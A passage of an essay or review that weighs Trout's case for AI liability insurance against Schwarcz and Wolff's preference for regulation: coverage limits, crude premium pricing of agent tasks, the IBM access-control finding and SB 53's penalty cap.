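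Insurance makes up for a developer's inability to pay only if it covers losses beyond the developer's own assets. If a developer worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage, it stands to lose only a tenth of the total. The $2 billion policy that Trout proposes making compulsory would hardly change that. The policy could still help by bringing in an insurer that pays for research and watches for dangers the developer would prefer to ignore, but only if the insurer can find them.

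The case for insurance is therefore weakest at the second step of the framework. Trout concludes that insurers would probably not achieve much by default, so he proposes a developers' mutual or compulsory cover. He also wants clearer rules on who is liable, so that insurers put their effort into preventing harm instead of disputing blame. His example is workers' compensation, which made employers clearly responsible for injuries at work. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and he credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers, though machinery and working practices were also changing.

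Trout argues that even crude insurance prices can reduce harm, because customers pay more when they do more. Suppose an insurer charges two cents for every task an AI agent performs, whatever the company's safety record. A company that would gain only one cent from a task will not use the agent for it. Agents then perform fewer tasks and cause fewer accidents, even if companies are no more careful than before.

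This effect is real, but it discourages safe uses as well as dangerous ones, and it works only if premiums are large enough to matter. Trout's compulsory cover might cost $200 million a year, but even that is only about 0.15 per cent of the $131 billion Anthropic had before its share sale. It seems unlikely to slow a race for a market that Trout thinks could be worth trillions.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to price AI risk crudely, and they see little benefit in such pricing. AI's rapid development makes past losses a poor guide, and they expect few insurers to pay for expert assessments of models, as with cyber risk. Public reports of AI incidents mostly cover failures that companies could not hide. AI losses are also spread over many kinds of policy, so there might be no single group of underwriters that learns enough about them.

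They also argue that nobody agrees on how to secure AI systems, so insurers have no precautions to reward. Their evidence includes an IBM study in which 97 per cent of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for their AI systems. But this finding also suggests that access controls would be a sensible first requirement, which insurers could impose now. It does not prove that access controls prevent breaches, since that would require the same figure for companies that had no breach.

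Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require audits, tests and reports of AI harms without waiting for insurers. They admit that regulators will make mistakes and face many of the same difficulties as insurers. But a law can compel a developer to provide access, and a regulator can require a safeguard without knowing whether it reduces the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 or to 0.9, a figure an insurer needs to offer a fair discount.

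Penalties for breaking such a law can be as weak an incentive as a small premium. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, caps financial penalties at $1 million. Trout also supports the law.

On present evidence, Schwarcz and Wolff have the better case for the largest AI risks, because no insurer has shown that it can price them and the cover for sale is too small to justify much monitoring. Trout's approach is more promising for deployers' ordinary losses, where insurers can require precautions they can check and will eventually learn from claims which ones work. Mandatory incident reports would speed up this learning if they recorded the model version and the safeguards in use, since insurers could then compare thousands of businesses without insuring them all.
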